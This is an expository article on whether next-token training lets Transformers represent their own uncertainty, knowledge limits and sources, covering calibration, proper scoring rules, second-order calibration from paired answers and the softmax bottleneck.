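# Can next-token training teach Transformers their own uncertainty, limits and sources?

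## What next-token training asks of a Transformer

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly computing how likely each possible next piece of text, called a token, is to follow. Nearly all current ones are Transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. Developers first train them on a single task, using a very large body of text. Given the text so far, the model must assign a high probability to the token that actually comes next. This is next-token training, and a model with no other training is called a base model. The task does not require a model to indicate how reliable a statement is, where its knowledge ends, or which document a claim came from. Users would like models to do all three, and researchers disagree about how much of this ability models pick up anyway from predicting text.

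Chat assistants also go through post-training, which is further training on instructions, preferences or rewards. According to *LLMs are not just statistical pattern matchers* (2025), reinforcement learning took half of the training computation for xAI's Grok 4. A finding about an assistant may therefore reflect its post-training, so base models are a cleaner test of what next-token training teaches.

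### From tokens to probabilities

Next-token prediction is older than Transformers. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (Williamson, 2026) traces it to Claude Shannon, who in 1948 produced imitation English by opening a book at random, reading until he met the current word, and writing down the word after it. This method fails for longer contexts because most sensible word sequences have never occurred anywhere. Williamson's example is "tickled an echidna", for which Google found no match. A useful predictor therefore has to generalise to contexts it has not seen.

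A Transformer's tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and gives each one an ID number. The model then replaces each ID with a vector, which is a long list of numbers. In an example from *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), "cat" becomes ID 1777 and then a vector such as [0.41, …, 0.97]. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention lets each vector take in information from the vectors at earlier positions, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. Each vector that comes out of a layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, a matrix turns the final hidden state into one score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to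 1.

Take a vocabulary of only three tokens, "Perth", "Sydney" and "Canberra", and the context "The capital of Australia is". Suppose the scores come out as 0, 2.30 and 4.49. Their exponentials are about 1, 10 and 89, so the probabilities are 0.01, 0.10 and 0.89. The cross-entropy loss for this position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token:

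| Actual next token | Probability given | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Perth | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Sydney | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Canberra | 0.89 | 0.12 |

Over a text of $N$ tokens, training minimises the average

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(t_i \mid t_1 \dots t_{i-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters.

If texts continue this context with "Canberra" 89% of the time, "Sydney" 10% and "Perth" 1%, the model above has an average loss of 0.38. A model that instead assigns them probabilities of 0.99, 0.009 and 0.001 has almost no loss when "Canberra" follows, but its average loss is 0.55 because its loss is so high when "Sydney" or "Perth" follows. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general rule that the expected loss reaches its minimum only when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies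 in the text.

Those are frequencies of text, and they may not match how often a claim is true. If a tenth of writers wrongly believe that Sydney is Australia's capital, 0.10 is the right probability for "Sydney". A model that has learned little about Australia might also output 0.10, and the output has no second number to distinguish the two cases. The hidden state behind it may hold thousands of numbers, but training doesn't specify what they should mean.

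### Calibration, and how little it demands

A predictor is calibrated when its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) use the statistician Dawid's example of a weather forecaster who is calibrated because it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. They also point out that calibration is a weak requirement, since a forecaster who announces the annual average chance of rain every day is calibrated too.

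A text predictor can also be perfectly calibrated while ignoring the context, if it always outputs the overall frequency of each token. If "the" makes up 5% of all tokens, the predictor gives "the" a probability of 5% at every position, and "the" does come next at 5% of positions.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, build this weakness into their definition. For them a predictor $\hat p$ is calibrated if there is some way of sorting inputs into groups, written $\Phi$, such that the prediction equals the average true probability within the group:

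$$\hat p(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p(y \mid X) \;\big|\; \Phi(X) = \Phi(x)\,\big].$$

The equation holds both for the token-frequency predictor, which puts every context into one group, and for an ideal predictor, which separates every pair of contexts that differ in what follows.

Two calibrated predictors can have different losses. Suppose half of all contexts lead to heads 90% of the time and the other half lead to heads 10% of the time. A predictor that lumps them together assigns heads a probability of 50% every time and has an average loss of 0.693. A predictor that separates them assigns 90% or 10% and has an average loss of 0.325. Both are calibrated, so low loss requires more than calibration, and good calibration is poor evidence that a model has used any information about the particular context. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an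 extreme case, in which a model that assigns every document the same probability gets a perfect score on the paper's measure of calibration without any knowledge of the language.

Text adds a further problem: a token probability is not yet a confidence in a claim, because one fact can be worded in many ways. Johnson and colleagues imagine asking a model about digit 5641 of π. The answer "That is 7" may have a low probability because the model is uncertain about the digit, or because a reply such as "Sure, it's an odd number" was also plausible.

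### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much a predictor knows. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates it with a fair coin, where no extra context or training data can improve on a prediction of 50%. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the predictor's lack of knowledge. Johnson and colleagues show that either kind can produce the same prediction. A predictor may give heads a 50% chance because the coin is fair, or because it cannot tell whether the coin is biased towards heads or tails.

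The standard decomposition puts figures on this. Write $Y$ for the outcome, $D$ for the data so far and $J$ for the hidden fact, here the direction of the bias. Then

$$H(Y \mid D) = H(Y \mid J, D) + I(J; Y \mid D).$$

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even if $J$ were known. The last term, the mutual information, is the epistemic uncertainty, the amount by which knowing $J$ would reduce the total. For a coin known to be fair, the total is 0.693, all of it aleatoric. For a coin biased 90/10 in an unknown direction, the total is also 0.693, but 0.325 is aleatoric and 0.368 is epistemic.

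Many papers define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this definition can contradict the formula. In its construction, every training example comes from a source of fair coin flips, but the question is about a second source that always outputs the same hidden bit. The formula classes the uncertainty about that bit as wholly epistemic, yet more data from the first source never reduces it, while a single observation of the second source removes it. Similarly, if no web page mentions a person, more web pages of the same sort will not reveal their birthday, but a birth certificate would. The line between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty also depends on what information a predictor may use. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) notes that two classes that overlap on one measured feature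 may separate once a second feature becomes available.

A **knowledge boundary** separates the questions a model can answer reliably from those it cannot. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) counts a fact as inside the boundary if at least one wording of the question gives the correct answer a probability above a set threshold, which must be over one half, and as outside if no wording does. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, distinguishes what a model's parameters contain from what tests have confirmed, so a badly worded test can make a model seem to know less than it does. **Provenance** is the source of a piece of information, either a training document or part of the current input. **Explicit structure** is anything in a model or its training that designers reserve for uncertainty, knowledge boundaries or provenance, such as a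 confidence output, a special token for "unsure", an embedding that labels the source of each passage, or a training target for any of these.

### The sceptical claim

Next-token training fits one probability distribution to each context. A statement's reliability or source can affect the loss only by changing which tokens are likely to follow. On the sceptical view, training preserves information about reliability, limits and sources only where it helps prediction, and a designer who wants the model to keep more must build in a way to represent it.

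Kelly (2026), in *Statistical Structure and the Failure of Pointing*, a preprint on the PhilSci Archive, argues a version of this about sources. Kelly treats training as compression that encodes what recurs across the training text and not what occurs once. The look of a citation and the cadence of expert hedging both recur, and Kelly calls such patterns "statistical structure". Kelly uses "indexical structure" for the recoverable link between an output and the evidence it came from, such as a particular experiment or page. A model can learn that citations look like "Smith (2019) shows that…", and even in which discussions Smith's name comes up. But Kelly argues that compression cannot preserve the link from the name to what Smith's text shows, because that link is a particular fact about a particular text. A scholar's citation can carry such a link because the scholar read the source and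 cited it on that basis.

Kelly derives a "Grounding Ceiling" from this. Greater predictive ability can improve accuracy and calibration, but it cannot make generation pass through the evidence. Scale makes this limit harder to see, since larger models write more convincing citations. Kelly argues that retrieval systems, which fetch documents and place them in the model's input, are not a counterexample, because the added retrieval component provides the link to a source.

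Kelly argues that links between particular claims and their sources do not recur, so training drops them. This looks wrong for well-known sources. Kalai and Vempala observe that even an uncited article tends to appear on CVs, institutional pages and several indexes, and they conclude that models are not statistically bound to invent reference titles. A statement such as "Smith found this in 2019" can recur in the training text much as a citation format does. Kelly also argues that a model that named the right source every time would still not have retraced the evidence. That may be true, but it leaves open whether a model can reliably indicate where a claim came from. Kelly proposes measuring how well an independent checker could recover the link between an output and its evidence, but acknowledges not having done this across deployed systems. Kelly accepts that calibration improves with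 scale, so the paper gives little support to doubts that next-token training can teach models their own uncertainty.

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) make the stronger claim that a Transformer cannot represent what it does and does not know. In their view, a low token probability shows only a lack of precedent in the training text, and a sentence such as "I don't know" is one more learned pattern. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that models learn how language behaves without forming beliefs about what is true. Ackermann and Emanuilov's evidence is a "Licensing Oracle", an external module that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and forces the system to abstain when the check fails. They report perfect abstention precision. This shows that an external checker can determine when to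 abstain if it has the relevant facts, but not that the Transformer lacked a usable signal of its own.

The sceptical claim becomes testable once it is in parts:

1. **The loss does not reward these properties.** This is a question about the training objective, and mathematical proofs bear on it.
2. **The hidden states do not hold them.** This is a question about trained models, and researchers can look inside to check.
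3. **Only explicit structure can supply them.** To test this, one has to compare models that have a reserved signal with models that do not.

Any one of these can be false while the others are true. Hidden states might hold a property that the loss never directly rewarded, because the model learned it along with something useful for prediction. Post-training might use ordinary sentences, with no reserved token or output, to add a property that the base model lacked. Even a clear trace in the hidden states would not show whether the model uses the information to choose its next token, or whether the information appears in its answer.

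### The case that prediction requires uncertainty

Opponents of the sceptical claim think it underrates what good prediction requires. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. Williamson illustrates the point with a geometry textbook proof in which one symbol is hidden. A reader with no mathematics can only guess the symbol. A mathematician can tell that it names a point, and someone who follows the geometry and has read the previous page can be nearly certain which point. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* adds that "next-token predictor" describes the task that shaped a system, which is a separate level of description from its internal workings.

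The loss bears on uncertainty because text continues, and earlier tokens can change the right prediction for later ones. For the earlier coin with an unknown 90/10 bias, the right prediction for the first flip is 50%, just as for a fair coin. Once heads has come up, the right prediction is 82% for the biased coin but still 50% for the fair one. On the biased coin's second flip, a predictor that stays at 50% has an average loss of 0.693, while one that updates has an average loss of 0.471. The loss therefore rewards treating the two coins differently, even though the right first prediction is the same for both. Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, generalise this to data whose order does not matter. They show that the sequence-prediction loss governs how well a model represents its uncertainty about the hidden cause, and that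 one can measure this uncertainty by having the model generate many continuations and seeing how much they vary. Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*, agree with the sceptics that a single prediction step cannot separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, though generating several steps can.

Riechers and colleagues point out that a predictor needs to remember more than the probabilities for the next word. Two detective stories may give the same probabilities for the next word, even though the clues in one point to the butler and those in the other to the cook. A predictor that keeps only those probabilities will do worse at predicting the culprit's name in the last chapter. This matters most for networks that must carry everything forward in one running memory, since a Transformer can look back at earlier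 tokens through attention. Still, *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports that small Transformers do hold probabilities over the hidden conditions of their data.

How far the argument applies depends on what later text reveals. A model predicting repeated flips of a coin does better if it tracks its uncertainty about the coin's bias, because later flips give evidence of that bias. When a document mentions a stranger's birthday only once, the loss still rewards spreading probability over the possible dates, but no later token depends on whether that spread came from ignorance or from chance.

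## What the training loss can and cannot reward

The first part of the sceptical claim concerns the training objective, and much of it can be settled mathematically. Cross-entropy rewards accurate probabilities. It may also reward an accurate account of how far to trust those probabilities, depending on how many independent answers to the same question the training data contain.

### Why the true probabilities minimise the loss

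A loss for forecasts assigns a penalty $L(q, y)$ to the forecast $q$ when the outcome turns out to be $y$. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) write $S(q, p)$ for the average penalty when outcomes follow the true distribution $p$. In their definition, the loss gives a **proper scoring rule** if

$$S(q, p) \ge S(p, p) \quad \text{for all } q \text{ and } p,$$

so that no forecast does better on average than the true probabilities. The rule is *strictly* proper if every other forecast does worse. Under a rule that is proper but not strictly proper, a false forecast may tie with the true one.

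Some natural-looking losses fail this test. Suppose the penalty is one minus the probability given to the actual outcome, and a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Forecasting a 60% chance of heads gives an average penalty of 0.48, while forecasting 100% gives 0.40, so training on this loss would teach a model to overstate its confidence.

Cross-entropy passes. Its average penalty splits into two terms:

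$$\sum_y p(y)\,[-\log q(y)] = \underbrace{-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)}_{\text{entropy } H(p)} + \underbrace{\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}}_{\text{divergence } D(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

The entropy depends only on the true distribution, so no forecast can reduce it. The divergence depends on the forecast, and it is never negative. To see why, use the fact that $\log t \le t - 1$ for every positive $t$, with equality only at $t = 1$. Summing over the outcomes that can occur,

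$$-D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} \le \sum_y p(y)\left(\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} - 1\right) = \sum_y q(y) - 1 \le 0.$$

The divergence is zero only when $q$ equals $p$, which makes cross-entropy strictly proper. In the earlier example about Australia's capital, the entropy is 0.38 and the overconfident model's average loss is 0.55, so its divergence is 0.17.

Other proper scoring rules split in the same way. In slides for a seminar on imprecise probability, Hüllermeier labels the divergence "epistemic" and the entropy "aleatoric". Calculating the two terms separately requires knowing $p$, but training yields only their sum. Johnson and colleagues point out that developers generally don't know the entropy of their data, so they can't tell how much of the remaining loss a better model could remove.

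### The coin and the unknown fact

Suppose a model has to predict how a fair coin landed and whether an obscure bridge opened in 1911 or 1912, and it has no information that favours either year. In both cases the best prediction is 50% for each option, with an average loss of 0.693. For the coin, all of that loss is entropy. The people who write about the bridge know the year, so the true distribution puts 100% on one answer, the entropy is zero and the whole 0.693 is divergence. The loss therefore rewards learning the year, but until the model has learned it, it gives the same 50% prediction for the bridge as for the coin.

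Now get two answers to each question. Toss the coin twice, and ask two people who know the bridge, without letting them confer. Call the options A and B:

| Two answers | Fair coin | Unknown fact |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 25% | 50% |
| A, B | 25% | 0% |
| B, A | 25% | 0% |
| B, B | 25% | 50% |

After the first answer, the right prediction for the coin's second result is still 50%, but the second answer about the bridge must match the first. A model that stays at 50% throughout has a total loss of 1.386 on either question. Copying the first answer reduces the bridge's total to 0.693. Doing the same with the coin, by putting 99% on a match, would raise the average loss on the second toss from 0.693 to 2.31.

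Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, give a medical example. A model assigns each X-ray in a set a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. The X-rays may all be ambiguous, or half may clearly show that a cast is needed and half that it isn't, but the model can't tell which are which. If one doctor labels each X-ray, the labels split evenly in both cases. Labels from a second, independent doctor distinguish the two cases, because the doctors will sometimes disagree about ambiguous X-rays but always agree about clear ones.

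### Why single outcomes are not enough

One response is to have the model output a second-order prediction, written $Q$, which is a probability distribution over probabilities. If $Q$ accurately reflects the model's uncertainty, it puts all its weight on 50% for the coin, but half on 0% and half on 100% for the bridge. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) shows that a standard measure of epistemic uncertainty is zero only when $Q$ puts all its weight on one probability, and never falls when $Q$ spreads out around the same average.

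Evidential deep learning methods train networks on ordinary data, with one outcome per example, to output such a $Q$. They are a clear case of explicit structure, since the designer reserves an output for the model's own uncertainty. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) examines the losses these methods use.

The simplest such loss is the ordinary loss averaged over probabilities drawn from $Q$. If $Q$ puts half its weight on 10% and half on 90%, the average cross-entropy is 1.20 whichever way the coin lands. If $Q$ puts all its weight on 50%, it is 0.693. Because cross-entropy is convex, spreading $Q$ out always raises this loss compared with putting all the weight on the mean of $Q$. Bengs and colleagues prove that the best $Q$ under this loss is a single point, however small the sample. After three heads in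 four tosses, the best $Q$ puts all its weight on a 75% chance of heads, which leaves no uncertainty about that chance.

The usual repair adds a penalty for moving $Q$ away from a uniform spread, with a weight $\lambda$ that the designer chooses. The paper proves that if $\lambda$ is too small, the best $Q$ is still a single point, and that if it is too large, $Q$ never settles on the truth. In a simulation with a fair coin, the researchers measured the spread of the best $Q$ on a scale from 0, for complete certainty, to 9.97, for a uniform spread. After ten tosses, the spread was 0 with $\lambda = 0.00001$, 7.38 with $\lambda = 0.1$ and 9.96 with $\lambda = 10$. The spread was almost the same after 1,000 tosses with $\lambda = 0.1$ (4.869) as after 100,000 tosses with $\lambda = 10$ (4.870), because the hundredfold increase in $\lambda$ offset the hundredfold increase in evidence.

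Could a cleverer loss do better? The 2023 paper asks whether any loss on single outcomes rewards honest second-order predictions as proper scoring rules reward ordinary ones. For strictly proper rules, the coin and the bridge are enough to show that none can. Let $C$ be the honest report for the coin and $F$ the honest report for the bridge. From the model's position, A and B are equally likely in both cases, so any report $R$ has the expected penalty

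$$\tfrac{1}{2}L(R, A) + \tfrac{1}{2}L(R, B)$$

in both cases. A strictly proper rule would have to give $C$ a lower expected penalty than $F$ for the coin, and $F$ a lower one than $C$ for the bridge. Both comparisons are between the same two numbers, so they cannot come out differently.

Bengs and colleagues prove their theorem under technical conditions on the loss. The published version, *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, acknowledges that these conditions don't completely rule out a suitable loss, though they cover a large class that includes the losses researchers had previously proposed. The short argument above doesn't need these conditions, but it rules out only strictly proper losses. A loss that ignores the spread of $Q$ and scores its average is still proper in the weak sense, but it gives an honest spread the same score as any other spread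 with the same average.

In *Can we trust our models?*, Hoarau (2026) proves a related result. Suppose that, among all inputs that receive the same $Q$, the average of $Q$ matches how often the outcome occurs. Then the spread of $Q$ carries no information about the outcome beyond what the average gives. The difference between the coin and the bridge is therefore of no use to someone betting on a single answer. Hoarau proposes matching averages in this way as a test of whether a model's epistemic uncertainty is trustworthy. The test seems too lenient, since a predictor that swapped its reports for the coin and the bridge would still pass. Both reports average 50%.

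Later work on evidential methods found the problems these proofs predict. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, show that the epistemic uncertainty these methods learn need not vanish even with infinite data. They think the methods work better as detectors of unfamiliar inputs. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, conclude that the resulting measures are relative and lack an absolute meaning. This counts against the idea that a model only lacks an output for its uncertainty, because evidential networks have one and single outcomes still don't teach them what its value should be.

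Bengs and colleagues attribute the failure to the loss comparing a distribution over probabilities with an outcome, when it would need to compare it with observed probabilities. They argue that such observations cannot exist even in principle, because each question has only one true distribution. From this they infer that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to start from a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data.

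### Learning from pairs of answers

Johnson and colleagues avoid this problem by making the second-order prediction describe a group of questions that the model treats as alike because it cannot tell them apart. Each question has one true distribution, but these distributions differ within the group, so there is a real spread to predict. They call a model *second-order calibrated* if it reports the average true probability in the group and the correct variances and covariances around it.

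Two independent answers per question reveal this spread. If $p(y)$ is the true probability of answer $y$ for a question drawn at random from the group, then

$$\Pr(Y_1 = y,\, Y_2 = y) - \Pr(Y_1 = y)^2 = \mathbb{E}[p(y)^2] - \mathbb{E}[p(y)]^2 = \mathrm{Var}[p(y)].$$

For the coin this is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and for the bridge it is 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25. The paper's main theorem generalises this calculation. A model calibrated in the ordinary sense at predicting pairs is also second-order calibrated about single answers, and every second-order calibrated predictor corresponds to exactly one calibrated pair predictor. Ordinary cross-entropy is therefore enough for training, provided the data consist of pairs.

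The authors compare the model to a student who peeks at a neighbour's paper. A student who knows the material gains nothing by peeking, so the amount a model "cheats" measures what it is missing. To measure this for an answer $y$, one scores $y$ twice, first without help and then with $y$ already in place as the first answer. Call the two probabilities $a$ and $b$. The epistemic variance is $a(b - a)$, and the paper's confidence score is $a/b$. Here are both for the coin, the bridge, and the earlier coin with a 90/10 bias in an unknown direction:

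| Case | $a$ | $b$ | Variance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin with unknown 90/10 bias | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| Unknown fact | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The square root of the variance is the typical distance between the model's probability and the true one. It is 0.4 for the biased coin, whose true probability is 0.9 or 0.1, and 0.5 for the bridge. A further theorem limits how often the model generates answers that a knowledgeable source would never give. If the pair predictor is calibrated, the share of such answers among those it generates is at most one minus the average confidence. For the bridge this limit is 50%, which is exactly how often a guess would be wrong. For the biased coin it is 39%, but the true share is zero because heads and tails are both always possible, so the limit can be far too high.

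To test the method, the researchers trained a small Transformer with 19 million parameters from scratch. Each training example was a request, such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π", followed by two randomly chosen true replies. Early digits came up more often than late ones. The model had learned that digit 236 is an eight, and when random sampling produced a false first reply about it, the second reply didn't follow the error.

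The model had not learned digit 2506. It gave the reply "That's spelled S E V E N" a probability of about 0.002 as a first answer and 0.024 after an identical first answer, for a confidence of 0.09. With ten equally likely digits, the ideal confidence is 0.10. "That is spelled with 5 letters" had a confidence of 0.28, against an ideal of 0.30, since three of the ten digit names have five letters. "Sure, that's six" had a confidence of 0.25, against an ideal of 0.10, so the method was far from exact on individual replies.

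Over the first 3,000 digits, the share of false statements usually stayed within the theoretical limit. Filtering by confidence let the model give more replies at a lower error rate than filtering by the probability of the reply or by agreement among repeated samples. Some confidence scores were above 1, which a calibrated model could not produce, and a few malformed replies scored 10,000 or more. The theorem assumes calibration over all possible pairs of sentences, which a real model only approximates.

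A second experiment used photographs, each labelled by at least 50 people. It tested whether a model's variance estimate matched its squared error in predicting how people's labels would divide. Two networks were trained on pairs, with two labels for the same image in each example, while the others received the same labels as separate examples. The better pair-trained network had a calibration error of 0.009, compared with 0.039 for an average over eight separately trained networks and 0.377 for an evidential network. Pairing the labels evidently helped, though the networks also differed in design.

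### What more than two answers add

Two answers give the average and the variance of the true probabilities, but different situations can share both. Suppose that in one group of coins, half land heads 90% of the time and half land heads 10% of the time. In a second group, 32% always land heads, 32% always land tails and 36% are fair. In both groups, the average chance of heads is 50%, two tosses of the same coin match 82% of the time, and three tosses all agree 73% of the time. The groups first differ at four tosses, which all agree 66% of the time in the first group and 69% in the second. The difference matters for false answers because a guess can be impossible in the second group but not in the first.

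Ahdritz and colleagues extend the theory to any number of answers. They call a model *higher-order calibrated* if each $Q$ it predicts equals the actual mixture of true distributions among all inputs that receive that $Q$. They prove that such a model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty equals the average true aleatoric uncertainty over those inputs, and that its estimate of epistemic uncertainty equals the average divergence of the true distributions from their mean. They prove both results without assumptions about how the data is generated. The results hold on average over groups of inputs, so a model may still be wrong about how ambiguous one particular X-ray is.

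The method requires several independent labels for each input. With $k$ labels and $m$ possible outcomes, it approximates the full mixture to within $m/(2\sqrt{k})$, in addition to any calibration error. With two outcomes and 100 labels, this bound is 0.1 on a scale that runs to 2. Two labels are enough if one measures uncertainty by squared error. The number of examples needed can grow as $m^k$, which makes the method difficult to apply to text, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 1.25 billion possible unordered pairs. For some questions, a second label is impossible to get. The paper's example is a health outcome, which happens only once per patient.

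Yes-or-no questions require less data. In *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) study how many two-label examples are needed to check a model's reported average and variance. After adding a little random noise to the model's outputs, they can estimate its second-order calibration error with a margin of error that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ examples. They prove that no method can do substantially better. The same data can also correct a badly calibrated model. Once the second labels exist, the margin of error therefore shrinks with more data at about the same rate for a model's account of its own ignorance as for its ordinary probabilities.

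### How far the results apply to text

The impossibility result concerns predictions that training scores against one outcome each. Language models train on sequences, and a sequence can contain more than one answer. For a text with a question $x$ followed by answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, the next-token loss on the answers is

$$-\log q(y_1 \mid x) - \log q(y_2 \mid x, y_1),$$

which is the loss that Johnson and colleagues use for pairs. They expect a model that predicts tokens in order to learn to copy from the first answer to the second whenever it lacks information that would make copying pointless. Their π model had no output reserved for uncertainty and simply read the two replies one after the other. A forum thread in which several people answer the same question, or a log of repeated coin tosses, could in principle teach the same lesson.

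However, much of the repetition in text restates a single outcome instead of giving a second, independent one. Suppose a sports reporter writes that the coin landed heads and mentions it again two paragraphs later. The second mention matches the first because it refers to the same toss. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) analyses this case. When a model trains on one answer entered twice, the two always match, so the model can estimate only the total uncertainty and cannot distinguish the coin from the bridge. Copied articles have the same effect.

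Separate writers may not be independent either. Two people who took the bridge's date from the same faulty website will give the same wrong year. In the pair theorem, the "true distribution" is whatever such people write, so a model that confidently predicted their shared mistake would count as having nothing left to learn.

Where the repeats occur also matters. When two documents state the year of the bridge and the model reads them separately, each statement is again a single outcome. Such repeats can teach the model the year, but they don't directly reward it for distinguishing an unknown year from a coin toss, because the first statement is not in its context when it predicts the second.

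A model might not need a second answer about the bridge if it learns from other texts that a bridge has only one opening year. An even split between two years would then be a sign of ignorance. This works only where people who know the answer all give the same one. In the photograph experiment, Johnson and colleagues included a method that assumes every question has a single right label, and therefore counts all uncertainty as ignorance. It put the epistemic variance at 0.142 when the actual squared error was 0.065. On a harder version of the task, with more disagreement among the labels, the figures were 0.682 and 0.161. Text adds another difficulty, because probability may be spread over different wordings of the same answer.

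The case for ordinary language models therefore rests partly on proof and partly on conjecture. Given independent answers and a calibrated pair predictor, the theorems guarantee that the difference between ignorance and chance appears in the model's probabilities. The π experiment shows that a Transformer can learn this approximately when every training example is a genuine pair. Large models plausibly learn some of the same ability from forums, repeated measurements and competing accounts, and apply it to questions that appear only once in training. The theorems don't establish how much independent repetition web text contains, or how well a model generalises from it.

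Even when text rewards a Transformer for distinguishing chance from ignorance, the reward comes at the second answer. The model can earn it by using attention to look back at the question and the first answer. The argument doesn't require the hidden states at the first answer to record whether a 50% prediction reflects chance or ignorance, or the model to put the difference into words. To detect the difference, a user may have to insert a candidate answer, as if from another source, and see how far the probabilities move.

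## How much capacity an uncertain prediction takes

Even when the loss rewards a well-judged spread of probability, a network has to store that spread in a limited number of parameters. Its matrices do limit what it can store, but not tightly enough to support the sceptical argument that compressing a vast body of text into them keeps only the dominant pattern and loses minority continuations, rare facts and particular sources.

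### The width of the last hidden state

The output matrix, which turns the $h$ numbers of the last hidden state into scores, has one row for each of the $d$ tokens in the vocabulary. In many large models $h$ is a few thousand, while $d$ is often 50,000 or more. In a table of scores with one row for every possible context and one column for every token, each row is a weighted sum of the same $h$ patterns, so the table has rank at most $h$.

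Real text may need more patterns than that. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proves that if the table of true log-probabilities has rank above $h + 1$, the model must get at least one context's distribution wrong, however good its earlier layers are. Researchers call this limit the **softmax bottleneck**.

The limit hardly matters for the single most likely token. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) prove that a width of 2 is enough to give the top token of every context its correct probability, to any precision and for any vocabulary size. Two dimensions can single out any token because each token's row of the output matrix can be a different point on a circle. A token's score measures how far its point lies in the direction of the hidden state, so a hidden state that points at a token gives it the highest score. Lengthening the hidden state then pushes that token's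 probability towards 1.

Predicting two equally likely tokens is harder than predicting one. Suppose the output vectors of four tokens form the corners of a square. The two diagonals share a midpoint, so for any hidden state, the tokens on one diagonal have the same average score as the tokens on the other. No hidden state can therefore score both tokens on one diagonal above both tokens on the other.

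Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, prove the general rule. A model can represent every possible set of $k$ equally likely tokens if and only if $h \ge 2k$, provided that the vocabulary has at least $2k+2$ tokens and more than $h$. To show that this width is enough, they place each token at a point $(t, t^2, \dots, t^h)$, with a different $t$ for each token. Its score is then a polynomial in $t$, and the hidden state sets the coefficients. Up to a constant, which softmax ignores, one available polynomial is

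$$-\prod_{j=1}^{k}(t - t_j)^2,$$

which reaches its maximum at exactly the $k$ chosen tokens. Its degree is $2k$, so it needs $2k$ dimensions. With fewer dimensions, a theorem of Radon's guarantees an obstruction like the crossing diagonals.

The last hidden state of the open model OLMo-2 13B has 5,120 numbers, so by this rule it can represent any set of 2,560 equally likely tokens. The construction assumes that the earlier layers can produce exactly the right hidden state. Zucchet and colleagues also prove a version that tolerates small errors. It needs a width of order $k\log(d/k)$, and the error it can tolerate shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{k}$.

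In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) tested whether the bottleneck explains the errors of real models. Izzo used Pythia, a family of base models with public training text, and counted which tokens followed each of about 84,000 contexts in that text. Izzo then fitted an output matrix of width 2,560 to these counts, with a freely chosen hidden state for each context. The fit was much closer to the counts than any trained Pythia model, including one with 12 billion parameters. Width therefore can't account for most of the models' error on these contexts, although Izzo leaves open whether the fit would stay this close with many more contexts.

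A narrow output matrix can also make learning harder. During training, the error signal starts as one number per vocabulary token, and the matrix compresses it to only $h$ numbers on the way back. Godey and Artzi measured a loss of 95–99% of the signal's magnitude in five model families. They also trained a Transformer of width 576 on a trivial language in which each text repeats one symbol. The model learned to repeat the symbol with a vocabulary of 16,384 but failed with 131,072, even though a width of 2 could in principle represent the solution. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still treats the bottleneck as a practical problem and adds a second prediction pathway to ease it.

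### Why ambiguous predictions cost more

Zucchet and colleagues define "ambiguity" as the number of tokens that could plausibly come next. In their theory, each context has $k$ equally likely next tokens, drawn at random from the vocabulary, and every other token has zero probability. For most of the analysis, they study only the output matrix and treat the hidden states as random directions.

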